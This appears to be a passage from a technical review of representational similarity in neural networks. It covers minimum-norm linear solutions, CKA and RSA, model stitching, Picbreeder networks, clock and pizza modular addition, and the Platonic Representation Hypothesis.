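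The last column matters most for comparing networks. To see why the minimum weight-norm solutions all have the same similarity matrix, take the least-squares map from inputs to outputs and factor it as $USV^{\top}$. This is its singular value decomposition, in which $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of positive stretching factors. Braun and colleagues prove that the minimum weight-norm solutions are exactly

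$$W_1=R\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top},\qquad W_2=U\sqrt{S}\,R^{\top},$$

where $R$ is any matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. Each layer does an equal share of the stretching, and only $R$ is free. The similarity matrix is then

$$(W_1X)^{\top}(W_1X)=X^{\top}V\sqrt{S}\,R^{\top}R\,\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top}X=X^{\top}VSV^{\top}X,$$

because $R^{\top}R$ is the identity. Individual activations still vary from one solution to another, but only by a rotation or reflection, which CKA and Euclidean RSA ignore. A similar argument works for the minimum representation-norm solutions. If the training inputs are linearly independent, their similarity matrix is the matrix square root of the targets' own similarity matrix.

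Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on which optimal weights the network has. In the general and least-squares classes, any matrix with linearly independent columns can replace $R$, and the hidden layer may also carry irrelevant directions, so the similarity matrix is almost unconstrained.

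They demonstrate this freedom with 16 items, such as a pea, which the network must place in a hierarchy of living things and objects. The inputs are random vectors, and each target is a list of 31 ones and zeros recording which categories the item belongs to. The hidden activations of one optimal network form a picture of an elephant when laid out as a grid. Its similarity matrix has a clear structure that doesn't match the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solutions, items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar activations. In the minimum weight-norm solutions, the similarities between activations reflect both the hierarchy and chance similarities among the random inputs.

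### Two networks that copy their inputs

A much smaller task shows the difference in numbers. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network must reproduce them. Network A uses the identity matrix in both layers. Network B uses

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=W_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-10\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product is the identity in both cases, so the networks give the same output for every possible input.

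| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations for (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden activations for (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Cosine between them | 0 | about 0.995 |
| Sum of squared hidden activations | 2 | 2.01 |
| Sum of squared readout weights | 2 | 201 |
| Total | 4 | about 203 |

Network A represents the two inputs as completely different, while network B represents them as almost the same and uses large readout weights to distinguish them. Network A belongs to both minimum-norm classes because its total of 4 is the smallest possible for this task. Network B is a least-squares solution with a task-agnostic representation.

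Linear regression wouldn't detect any of this. Multiplying A's activations by B's first-layer matrix gives B's activations, and multiplying B's by the inverse matrix gives A's, so the regression score is 1 in both directions. CKA would also be 1 for these two inputs, but only because centring turns any two distinct points into a vector and its negative. If we add the input (0, 0), which both networks also copy correctly, CKA drops to about 0.32.

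The regression score is perfect here because the task has no irrelevant directions. Braun and colleagues ran simulations on random tasks with six inputs, two outputs and only four training examples, which allows both irrelevant and unobserved directions. They repeatedly disturbed the weights and returned them to the set of optimal solutions, so the hidden layer changed while task performance stayed the same. They then predicted one network's activations from another's.

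How well one network's representation predicted another's depended mainly on the class of solution, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Least-squares solutions were the best predictors, even of networks that computed a different function. This makes sense because a hidden layer that carries all four directions in the data can fit almost any pattern over four examples. The worst scores came from predicting a task-agnostic representation from a task-specific one, which lacks the directions irrelevant to the task.

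RSA scores fluctuated throughout the walk when a comparison involved a task-agnostic solution, even when both networks computed the same function. Scores between task-specific solutions were stable, but a minimum representation-norm solution and a minimum weight-norm solution to the same task didn't match perfectly.

These results matter for neuroscience, where researchers often take a high regression score as evidence that a network and a brain area process information similarly. *Keynote & Tutorial* (2026), from the computational neuroscience conference CCN, says that neural network theory challenges common assumptions, including the idea that systems that compute the same function have aligned representations.

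### What makes one solution better than another

If many representations solve a task equally well, the task-specific ones might have some other advantage. Braun and colleagues test three possible advantages.

Among the networks with the lowest training error, those that also have the lowest error on a new dataset are the ones whose product $W_2W_1$ correctly handles directions absent from the training data. This restricts the product but still allows task-agnostic hidden layers, so better generalisation doesn't favour task-specific ones.

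Robustness to input noise doesn't favour them either. If we add independent noise with variance $\sigma_x^2$ to every input, the expected loss rises by

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2.$$

Input noise harms networks A and B equally because their weight matrices have the same product. The least-squares solutions minimise this harm, and many of them are task-agnostic.

Noise in the weights is different. It creates errors in two main ways: the readout amplifies disturbances in the first layer, and disturbances in the readout multiply the hidden activations. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over $P$ training examples is

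$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\Big),$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on which optimal weights we choose. The other two terms are exactly what the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. These solutions are therefore the most robust to weight noise, and they all have the same task-specific similarity matrix.

In the copying task, the two terms add up to 4 for network A and about 203 for network B. If every weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected loss is about 0.02 for A and 1.02 for B. A network that always output zeros would do better than B, with a loss of 0.5. For example, if B's lower-left first-layer weight rises from 0 to 0.1, the hidden activations for (1, 0) become (1, 0.1), which were previously the activations for (0, 1), so B outputs (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). The same change makes A output (1, 0.1), a small error.

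Generalisation and the effect of input noise on outputs depend only on the function a network computes. A and B compute the same function, so no test of outputs alone can favour A. Any pressure towards similar activations must act on how the weights implement the function. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights could create this pressure, but they describe it as a bias of training and not a general principle.

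The pressure from weight noise may also be fairly weak. The theorem identifies the most robust similarity matrix, but other matrices can be nearly as robust. In the copying task, one solution's two hidden vectors have a cosine of 0.5, and its total is about 4.62, only 15% above the minimum. Small weight noise therefore adds about 15% more loss than it does in network A. The noise strongly penalises extreme cases like B but allows moderate differences between networks.

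### Elephants in a digit classifier

Nobody has a complete description of the optimal weights for general nonlinear networks, even those with two layers, so Braun and colleagues studied these networks through experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units from small random weights. The network learned a task-specific representation, with a similarity matrix that reflected the digit classes. They then adjusted the weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a grid, looked like a picture of two elephants. Throughout, they required the network to keep predicting the same label for every training image.

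This demonstration preserves only the predicted labels on the training set, so the probabilities and the predictions on new images could have changed. A separate experiment used only changes that preserve the network's outputs exactly, and these were also enough to produce a task-agnostic similarity matrix.

To see whether such changes made networks more fragile, they trained networks from eight random initialisations and altered each in four ways. One alteration used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units, and the others added units or changed weights that are never used on the training data.

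| Change to the trained network | Test error with input noise | Test error with weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up incoming weights and scale down outgoing weights | no worse | worse |
| Add units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | no worse | worse |
| Copy units and halve the outgoing weights | no worse | somewhat worse, because noise partly averages out |
| Change weights on directions absent from the training images | worse | no worse |

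With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. The pattern matches the linear theory, though not every row is directly relevant to similarity between representations. Scaling every unit by the same factor, or copying every unit the same number of times, only rescales the similarity matrix, so CKA would count the old and new networks as identical. The most informative case is the added units with zero outgoing weights, which can change the similarity matrix but don't affect the output until noise makes those weights nonzero.

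### Does training produce such pairs?

Braun and colleagues built their strangest networks on purpose, and their theorems don't cover which solutions training tends to find. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question more directly by comparing networks that draw the same picture but were found by different search methods.

Each of their networks takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. Running a network on every pixel produces a picture of its behaviour over the whole grid. The activations of a single hidden unit also form a picture, so we can look at what each unit contributes.

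One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated and combined the networks that generated those images, gradually adding units and connections. Visitors could publish their results for others to build on, and people found many of the best images without setting out to make them.

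Kumar and colleagues selected evolved networks that produce pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each one as a standard layered network that performs the same computation, then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 training steps on all the pixels of a 256 × 256 image, the trained networks' pictures looked identical to the originals.

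The two networks' hidden units look very different. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output layer, and many hidden units show irregular patterns that look little like a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. The network encodes one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and features that should be independent interfere with each other. The ideal is the opposite, a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

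They also changed individual weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved networks, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and another swings the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained copies, similar changes mostly distort the picture. The evolved networks' advantage is that small changes to their weights produce other sensible pictures. These networks aren't necessarily more robust to weight noise in the sense that Braun and colleagues use, because opening the skull's mouth increases the error just as a distortion does.

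Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained networks had the same features as the evolved ones, only spread across units differently. They re-expressed each layer of the trained skull network along the directions in which its activations varied most. The features then looked slightly more organised, but still far less so than in the evolved network. Changing the weights along random directions also distorted the trained network's output, but changed the evolved network's output in meaningful ways. The trained networks remained fractured when they used only ReLUs, so the unusual mix of activation functions inherited from Picbreeder doesn't explain the result.

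These checks make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, but the comparison is still mostly visual. Kumar and colleagues report no CKA, CCA or other similarity score, so we can't say how different the networks are by the measures used elsewhere in the field.

A later experiment gives a less subjective reason to think the difference is real. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks further on only some of their inputs and checked whether their outputs for the other inputs got worse. For the function $|x|$, they built some networks by hand so that a single weight could change the slope on both sides of zero, and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly trained all these networks towards a different slope and back, using only inputs of zero or more. The hand-built networks kept the correct outputs for negative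 inputs much better, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over trained copies in drawing pictures. So networks with the same outputs can respond differently to the same further training. The advantage depends on the new task, because a large change in slope could still break the hand-built networks' symmetry.

It's unclear how far the skull, butterfly and apple results apply to ordinary training. Each comparison includes only one conventionally trained network, since the Picbreeder networks evolved over many generations with people guiding them. Two networks trained by gradient descent might be fractured in much the same way. Evolution alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which NEAT was given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target and produced much more bloated networks than the originals. They suspect that searching without a fixed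 goal matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

The networks were also small, and each learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have fractured representations too, but most of their evidence comes from the models' answers. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake. It might have a more unified method of addition or just better coverage of the same cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on more data might unify a network's representation, but they doubt it would help in areas where data are scarce.

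Architecture also affects which features a network learns. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised its weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of the resulting features were symmetric and partly organised, but training never recovered the evolved solution. They also tried removing units whose activations closely matched those of another unit, then retraining the network. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features.

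To measure the improvement, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and asked an AI vision model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their pruning method scored above zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while three other pruning methods scored zero on all of them. The results depended heavily on depth, and the best depth was different for each picture. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the vision model is an imperfect judge, but the experiments suggest that fractured representations are a common but not inevitable result of gradient descent.

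Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, trained in the ordinary way on memory and decision-making tasks. They found that networks with equal performance could have very different internal solutions. Some of this variety may arise because the networks behave differently on other inputs.

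Even so, ordinary training seems to reach only some of the available solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier networks' activity. This finds solutions with different representational geometry that standard training doesn't reach. So the full set of networks that can perform a task is a poor guide to how much networks will differ after ordinary training.

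## Do networks trained separately on the same task end up alike inside?

Two networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, usually have similar early layers and less similar late ones. Researchers find large differences between the networks when they match single units, but much smaller ones when they allow a linear map between whole layers.

### Some units reappear in every network and others don't

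In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, starting each copy from different random weights. The classifier's design followed AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The four networks were almost equally accurate, ranking the right answer first for between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images.

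To compare two networks, Li and colleagues recorded each unit's activations over the whole validation set. They then looked for the unit in the same layer of the other network whose activations correlated most strongly with those of the first unit. In these convolutional layers, a unit is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image.

| Layer | Number of units | Units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 |
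|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Some features therefore appear reliably in separate training runs, while others are specific to one network. Matching by mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, gave much the same pairs.

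Matching single units can understate the similarity, though, because two networks may divide the same features among their units differently. So Li and colleagues also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, about five units were enough in the first layer, and two or three in the second. In layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the representations differed or the fitting had failed.

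### Labels, width and learning rate

A network can fit a training set without learning anything that applies to new images. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with the labels randomly shuffled, in the same way for all five. Both groups reached nearly zero training error. They measured similarity with a version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) that gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity.

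The early layers were about equally similar in all ten networks. In the later layers, the generalising networks resembled each other much more than the memorising ones did. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the generalising networks, even though they had all learned the same labels.

The memorising networks gave nearly identical outputs on the training images, but their later layers differed, which is evidence against a simple link from outputs to activations. However, their outputs on test images also differed, so the networks didn't behave alike in general. The generalising networks agreed on both sets of images, but even their later layers were far from identical.

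Morcos and colleagues also varied the networks' width from a quarter of the standard width to seven times the standard. Wider networks were more alike and more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96. Because width changed both accuracy and similarity, this experiment can't show whether better performance itself makes networks more similar.

In a third experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture at several learning rates. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. When they compared the networks' eighth layers, the networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four. All the networks had similar training error, and many had similar test accuracy. The clusters also matched groups that earlier work had found by removing units and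 measuring how accuracy fell. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ internally in consistent ways that depend on how they were trained.

Kornblith and colleagues found the same effect of width with their own measure, CKA. As networks became wider, CKA between separate runs approached 1, and it did so at smaller widths for the early layers than for the later ones. They also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the resemblance.

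In the same study, two CIFAR-10 networks shared only about ten important directions in the 64-unit layer before the output, the same as the number of classes. The task seems to fix these directions and leave much of the rest free to vary. CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance, so the score can be high even when the networks differ in the others.

### Putting one network's layers into another

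None of these scores shows whether one network could use another's activations. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used stitching to test this. They described two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each training run produces representations that are incompatible with those from other runs. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

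If good networks end up alike inside, the early layers of one should work with the late layers of another. Bansal and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, using six designs. They connected the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other through a small trained layer, and tried the connection at different depths. The hybrids' error rates were at most about 3 percentage points higher than those of the originals. The result was similar when the two networks learned from separate sets of images. As a control, they took the early layers from an untrained network, and the error rose sharply, especially when the connection came late. This suggests that the small connecting layer wasn't simply learning the task by itself.

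They also joined ordinary ImageNet classifiers to self-supervised networks, which learn features from unlabelled images and need labels only for a simple classifier at the end. Accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, it fell by at most 3 points, but CKA between the same two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

Bansal and colleagues think stitching measures similarity more sensibly than CKA in such cases. If we added 1,000 units with random activations to a layer, CKA would fall, but a joining layer could give them zero weight and the network would work as before. But stitching also misses any real difference that the receiving layers don't use.

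Representations from better networks could improve weaker ones. When Bansal and colleagues took early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images and put them into one trained on 10,000, the second network's accuracy rose. They also trained a network only to separate animals from objects, and the first half of its layers worked about as well as the same layers from a network trained on all ten classes. Labels mattered more in the later layers, though completely random labels made even the early layers worse.

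### Alignment appears early in training

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared networks both during and after training. They trained pairs of networks from four convolutional designs (two ResNets and two VGGs) on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each layer, they fitted a map from one network's activations to the other's and correlated the predicted activations with the real ones. The map could be a reordering of units, a rotation or reflection (the Procrustes method), or any linear map.

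All three scores were highest in the early layers and tended to fall with depth. Linear maps did only slightly better than rotations, which suggests that separate runs mostly preserve the distances between inputs. This was not guaranteed, because a linear map could translate perfectly between the two networks in the copying task even though the distances between inputs were very different in each.

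Reordering units gave lower scores, from about 0.2 in the worst-matched layers to about 0.8 in the best-matched. To check whether individual units mattered, Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's activations before looking for the best reordering. In convolutional networks, this lowered the score in almost every layer. For one ResNet trained on ImageNet, the highest score fell from 0.72 to 0.58 and the lowest from 0.20 to 0.15. Separately trained convolutional networks therefore tend to have individual units for the same features, as well as similar overall geometry. Random rotation made no difference to the scores of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their separate runs matched about as well along arbitrary directions as along individual units.

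The most surprising result is that most of the alignment, as measured by rotation, was already there after the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Accuracy continued to improve after that, and the networks trained for 80 or 100 epochs in total. The earliest layers were well aligned even before training, and training sometimes made them slightly less so. The same pattern appeared when Kapoor and colleagues compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one, and it also appeared in self-supervised networks.

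Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared images, architecture and early learning do more to align networks than the final solution to the task. The timing supports only part of this conclusion, because one epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs, from which a network can learn a lot about the task. They didn't establish when within that epoch the alignment appears, and they acknowledge that their measures might miss later changes. The memorisation experiment also suggests that labels matter in the later layers, because shuffling the labels reduced similarity there while the images and architecture stayed the same.

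The similarity may also be limited to familiar inputs. Kapoor and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and pictures with added noise. Early layers were about as well aligned as on ordinary photographs, but later layers were less aligned. Alignment there was highest on the image sets that the networks classified most accurately. Two networks that process a photograph of a dog similarly can therefore process a sketch of one quite differently, and a comparison based only on ordinary photographs would miss this.

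### A successful stitch proves less than it seems to

Bansal and colleagues concluded from the success of their hybrids that separately trained networks have essentially equivalent representations. But *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that networks relying on completely different information can also form successful hybrids.

Smith and colleagues' main experiment used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the basic version, each digit always had the same colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, so a network could get the right answer from either colour or shape. They then trained some networks on images where only the shape predicted the label, and others on images where only the colour did. They connected the early layers of a colour network to the late layers of a shape network through a joining layer, which they trained on the basic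 images. The hybrid was more accurate than the original shape network, whichever layer they chose for the join, so the two networks were fully compatible by the usual standard.

To rule out the possibility that the colour network had still passed on some information about shape, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour and joined it to a classifier of grey digits. They trained and tested the joining layer on colour patches alone, so there were no shapes to pass on. They also tried larger networks, different kinds of data, and random vectors arranged in one cluster per class.

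| Source of the early activations | Network supplying the late layers | Accuracy of the hybrid | Accuracy of the second network on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of colour patches | Classifier of grey digits | 100% at every join | 99% |
| Clusters of random vectors | ImageNet classifier | 5% at the earliest join, 97% at the third, 100% after that | 76% |
| ImageNet classifier, tested on ten classes | Birdsong classifier | 15% at the earliest join, 88% at the last | 78% |
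| ImageNet classifier trained to rely on shape | Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 11% at the earliest join, 49% at the last | 76% |

Smith and colleagues think the main reason is that the activations were well clustered. Simple algebra shows why that could be enough. Suppose that the images of each class $c$ have activations close to some vector $m_c$ in the first network, and let $t_c$ be an activation vector that the second network assigns to its own class $c$. If none of the vectors $m_c$ is a weighted sum of the others, there is a matrix $S$ with

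$$Sm_c=t_c\quad\text{for every class } c.$$

A linear joining layer can learn this matrix from the labels, whatever the clusters stand for. Joining layers in convolutional networks are more restricted, because they apply the same small matrix at each position in the image, but the principle is similar. Smith and colleagues also joined a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The hybrid learned the new labels well, especially when the join was at a late layer. When they added more noise to the random clusters, making them overlap, the hybrid's accuracy fell.

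The criticism applies most strongly to late layers, where a good classifier has already separated the classes. In the ImageNet classifier, random clusters failed at the first two joins, although Smith and colleagues suspect that training the joining layer for longer might have helped. The untrained network in Bansal and colleagues' control also failed. A successful stitch still shows that the first network separates the inputs in a way the second can use, but it doesn't show that both networks recognise them by the same features.

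A reply, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), agrees that the problem is real and argues that it arises because standard stitching doesn't account for a network's invariances, which are the input changes the network ignores. For example, a colour classifier ignores a change of digit if the background stays the same.

The reply also considers how to train the joining layer. If the layer is trained only to produce the right outputs, it can exploit quirks in the receiving network, which makes the test too lenient. If it must reproduce the receiving network's usual activations, the test can be too strict, because later layers may not use some of those activations. As a compromise, the reply proposes matching the activations in the layers after the join, up to the last hidden layer. For the coloured digits, though, closer matching may not be enough. If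 every 0 in the test images is red, a network that detects red and one that detects the shape of a 0 will still sort the images in the same way. Telling them apart requires images in which the colour doesn't match the shape, such as a 0 that isn't red.

### Adding numbers on a circle

For a few small tasks, researchers can work out a network's algorithm from its weights as well as compute similarity scores. One is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. Adding hours on a clock works this way with $p=12$, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

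*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that trained networks use for this task. Both begin by placing each number on a circle:

$$E_a=\big(\cos w_ka,\ \sin w_ka\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency. It determines how many times the numbers wind around the circle before returning to the start.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It gets the position of the sum from products of the coordinates:

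$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\sin w_kb,$$

with a similar formula for the sine. The network then gives the highest logit to the number at that position.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which usually lies inside the circle:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends on the difference, and when it is negative, the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the centre. The network therefore has to treat opposite sides as the same answer, so each answer has two opposite slices, like those of a pizza.

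With $p=5$ and $k=1$, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart. The three pairs below all add up to 4, which is at 288° on the circle.

| Numbers | Their angles | Sum of the angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 144°, 144° | 288° | 144° | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 72°, 216° | 288° | 144° | 0.31 |
| 0 and 4 | 0°, 288° | 288° | 324° | 0.81 |

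The clock algorithm gives 288° each time. The midpoints lie at 144° or 324°, which are opposite directions on the same line. Doubling either angle gives 288° after removing full turns.

The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which two ReLUs can compute. *The Clock and the Pizza* argues that networks with no built-in tendency to multiply may therefore be more likely to learn the pizza algorithm.

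A clock network and a pizza network can also make the same predictions but give different probabilities. In the ideal clock algorithm, the logits depend only on the sum of the two numbers. In the pizza algorithm, they also depend on the difference between the numbers, because the signal is weaker when the midpoint is close to the centre, as it is for 1 and 3. A pizza network can compensate by using several frequencies, since a midpoint near the centre at one frequency may be far from it at another.

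### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem explains how remainders can identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4.

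One of the pizza networks adds numbers with $p=59$, and one group of its units has frequency 15. At this frequency, adding 4 to a number moves it $4\times15/59=60/59$ of a turn around the circle, or one full turn plus about 6°. Numbers 4 apart therefore land in almost the same place, and a unit in this group that responds strongly to $a$ also responds strongly to $a+4$ and $a-4$. The group can narrow the answer to a set of numbers spaced roughly 4 apart, much as knowing the answer's remainder when divided by 4 would. Groups with other frequencies produce sets with other spacings, and the correct answer is the number that fits all of them best. The method is approximate because 59 is prime and can't be divided into equal groups of this kind.

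The same pattern appears in a clock network, where each group of units contributes its own set of likely answers. The pizza network's units also look just like simpler units once the inputs are relabelled to remove the effect of frequency. This is good evidence that the two kinds of network share a strategy, but they still differ in that one multiplies and the other takes absolute values. Whether we count one algorithm or two depends on how much of that detail we include.

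Similarity scores group the networks in yet another way. Suppose, for simplicity, that each network uses a single frequency. A clock and a pizza with the same frequency place the numbers at the same points on the circle, so the CKA between their first representations is 1. But two clocks with different frequencies can have a CKA of 0. With $p=5$, frequency 1 arranges the numbers around the circle in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, while frequency 2 arranges them as 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. Over all five numbers, neither coordinate in one arrangement correlates with either coordinate in the other. CCA and linear regression also give 0, and no two numbers are nearest neighbours in both arrangements.

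| Level of description | Clock and pizza with the same frequency | Two clocks with different frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | same | same |
| Positions of the numbers on the circle (CKA) | 1 | 0 |
| Operation that combines the numbers | different | same |
| Approximate remainder strategy | same | same |

Networks with several frequencies can share some of them, so their scores would often fall between these extremes. Still, the example shows that two networks can use the same algorithm and get a low similarity score, or use different algorithms and get a high score in one layer. We can tell these cases apart in modular addition because we know what the weights compute. Researchers don't understand large image classifiers as completely, so when two of them get a low score, it is hard to know whether they use different methods or implement the same method differently.

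## Do better models resemble each other more?

More capable models tend to resemble each other more, at least in which inputs they represent as similar. The main evidence comes from Huh and colleagues, who compared networks with different designs, training data and goals rather than separate training runs of one design. The agreement they found is well above chance but far from complete. In later analyses, researchers dispute how much of the networks' internal structure it covers.

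### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues collected 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers of various sizes, trained for tasks such as classifying photographs, filling in hidden parts of images, or matching images with captions. The other 61 were ResNets, an older convolutional design. One had random weights, and the other 60 were trained without labels on collections of photographs or artificial images.

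Huh and colleagues measured competence on 19 image classification tasks from VTAB, a standard benchmark. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its representation, with at most 10,000 training examples per task. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. For example, if the best model classified 90% of a task's images correctly, the others needed 72%.

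Huh and colleagues then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and compared the models within each group, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k=10$ over 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks had higher scores with each other, while the weak models varied more.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of competence because the models also differed in other ways. Forty-nine of the 78 were small ResNets, each trained on a different image collection, and many of those collections were artificial. These ResNets were probably many of the less competent models. Because their training data differed, we would expect their representations to vary even if competence had no effect.

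### Matching pictures with their captions

A second experiment compared vision models with language models trained only on text, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model processed the pictures and the language model processed the captions, so each model had one activation vector per pair. Suppose a picture of a harbour is among the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a lighthouse in the vision model. If the two models represent the pairs similarly, the two captions should also be neighbours in the language model. The nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common.

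Nobody knows in advance which layers of two such different models should correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They averaged the language model's activations over all the words in a caption because the activations for the last word alone showed no strong agreement.

The better a language model predicted web text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. More capable vision models also matched the language models better. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together, matched them best, but the match weakened after further training on image classification. Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. A generally better language model could score higher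 on both, so this last result doesn't show that matching a vision model improves reasoning.

The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

Some of the gap may come from the captions, which leave out much of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues tested this by having a language model shorten very detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Longer descriptions gave higher agreement with the vision models. Two perfect models could therefore score well below 1 on Wikipedia captions.

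The choice of measure also affected the result. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind of data. They switched to nearest neighbours because they considered CKA too strict for their purpose. That argument is reasonable, but they made the choice after seeing CKA's weak result. They do also report results for several alternatives. In one test, they restricted CKA to each item's nearest neighbours and varied the number of neighbours. The trend was clearest with few neighbours and weakened as the number grew.

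### From agreement to a model of reality

In these experiments, more capable models agreed more about which inputs are close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), conjectures that networks with different data and goals are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues offer reasons to expect this convergence, based on the number of tasks networks are trained on, their size and a bias towards simplicity, but the measured trend doesn't depend on these arguments.

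They do give one mathematical account of what the shared model could be. They imagine a world made of separate events, which different instruments record as pictures, words or sounds. Each event produces exactly one picture and one word, and each picture or word comes from exactly one event. A network then learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Researchers call this contrastive learning. If the network learns the task perfectly, and the world meets a smoothness condition, the inner products of its activation vectors satisfy

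$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c.$$

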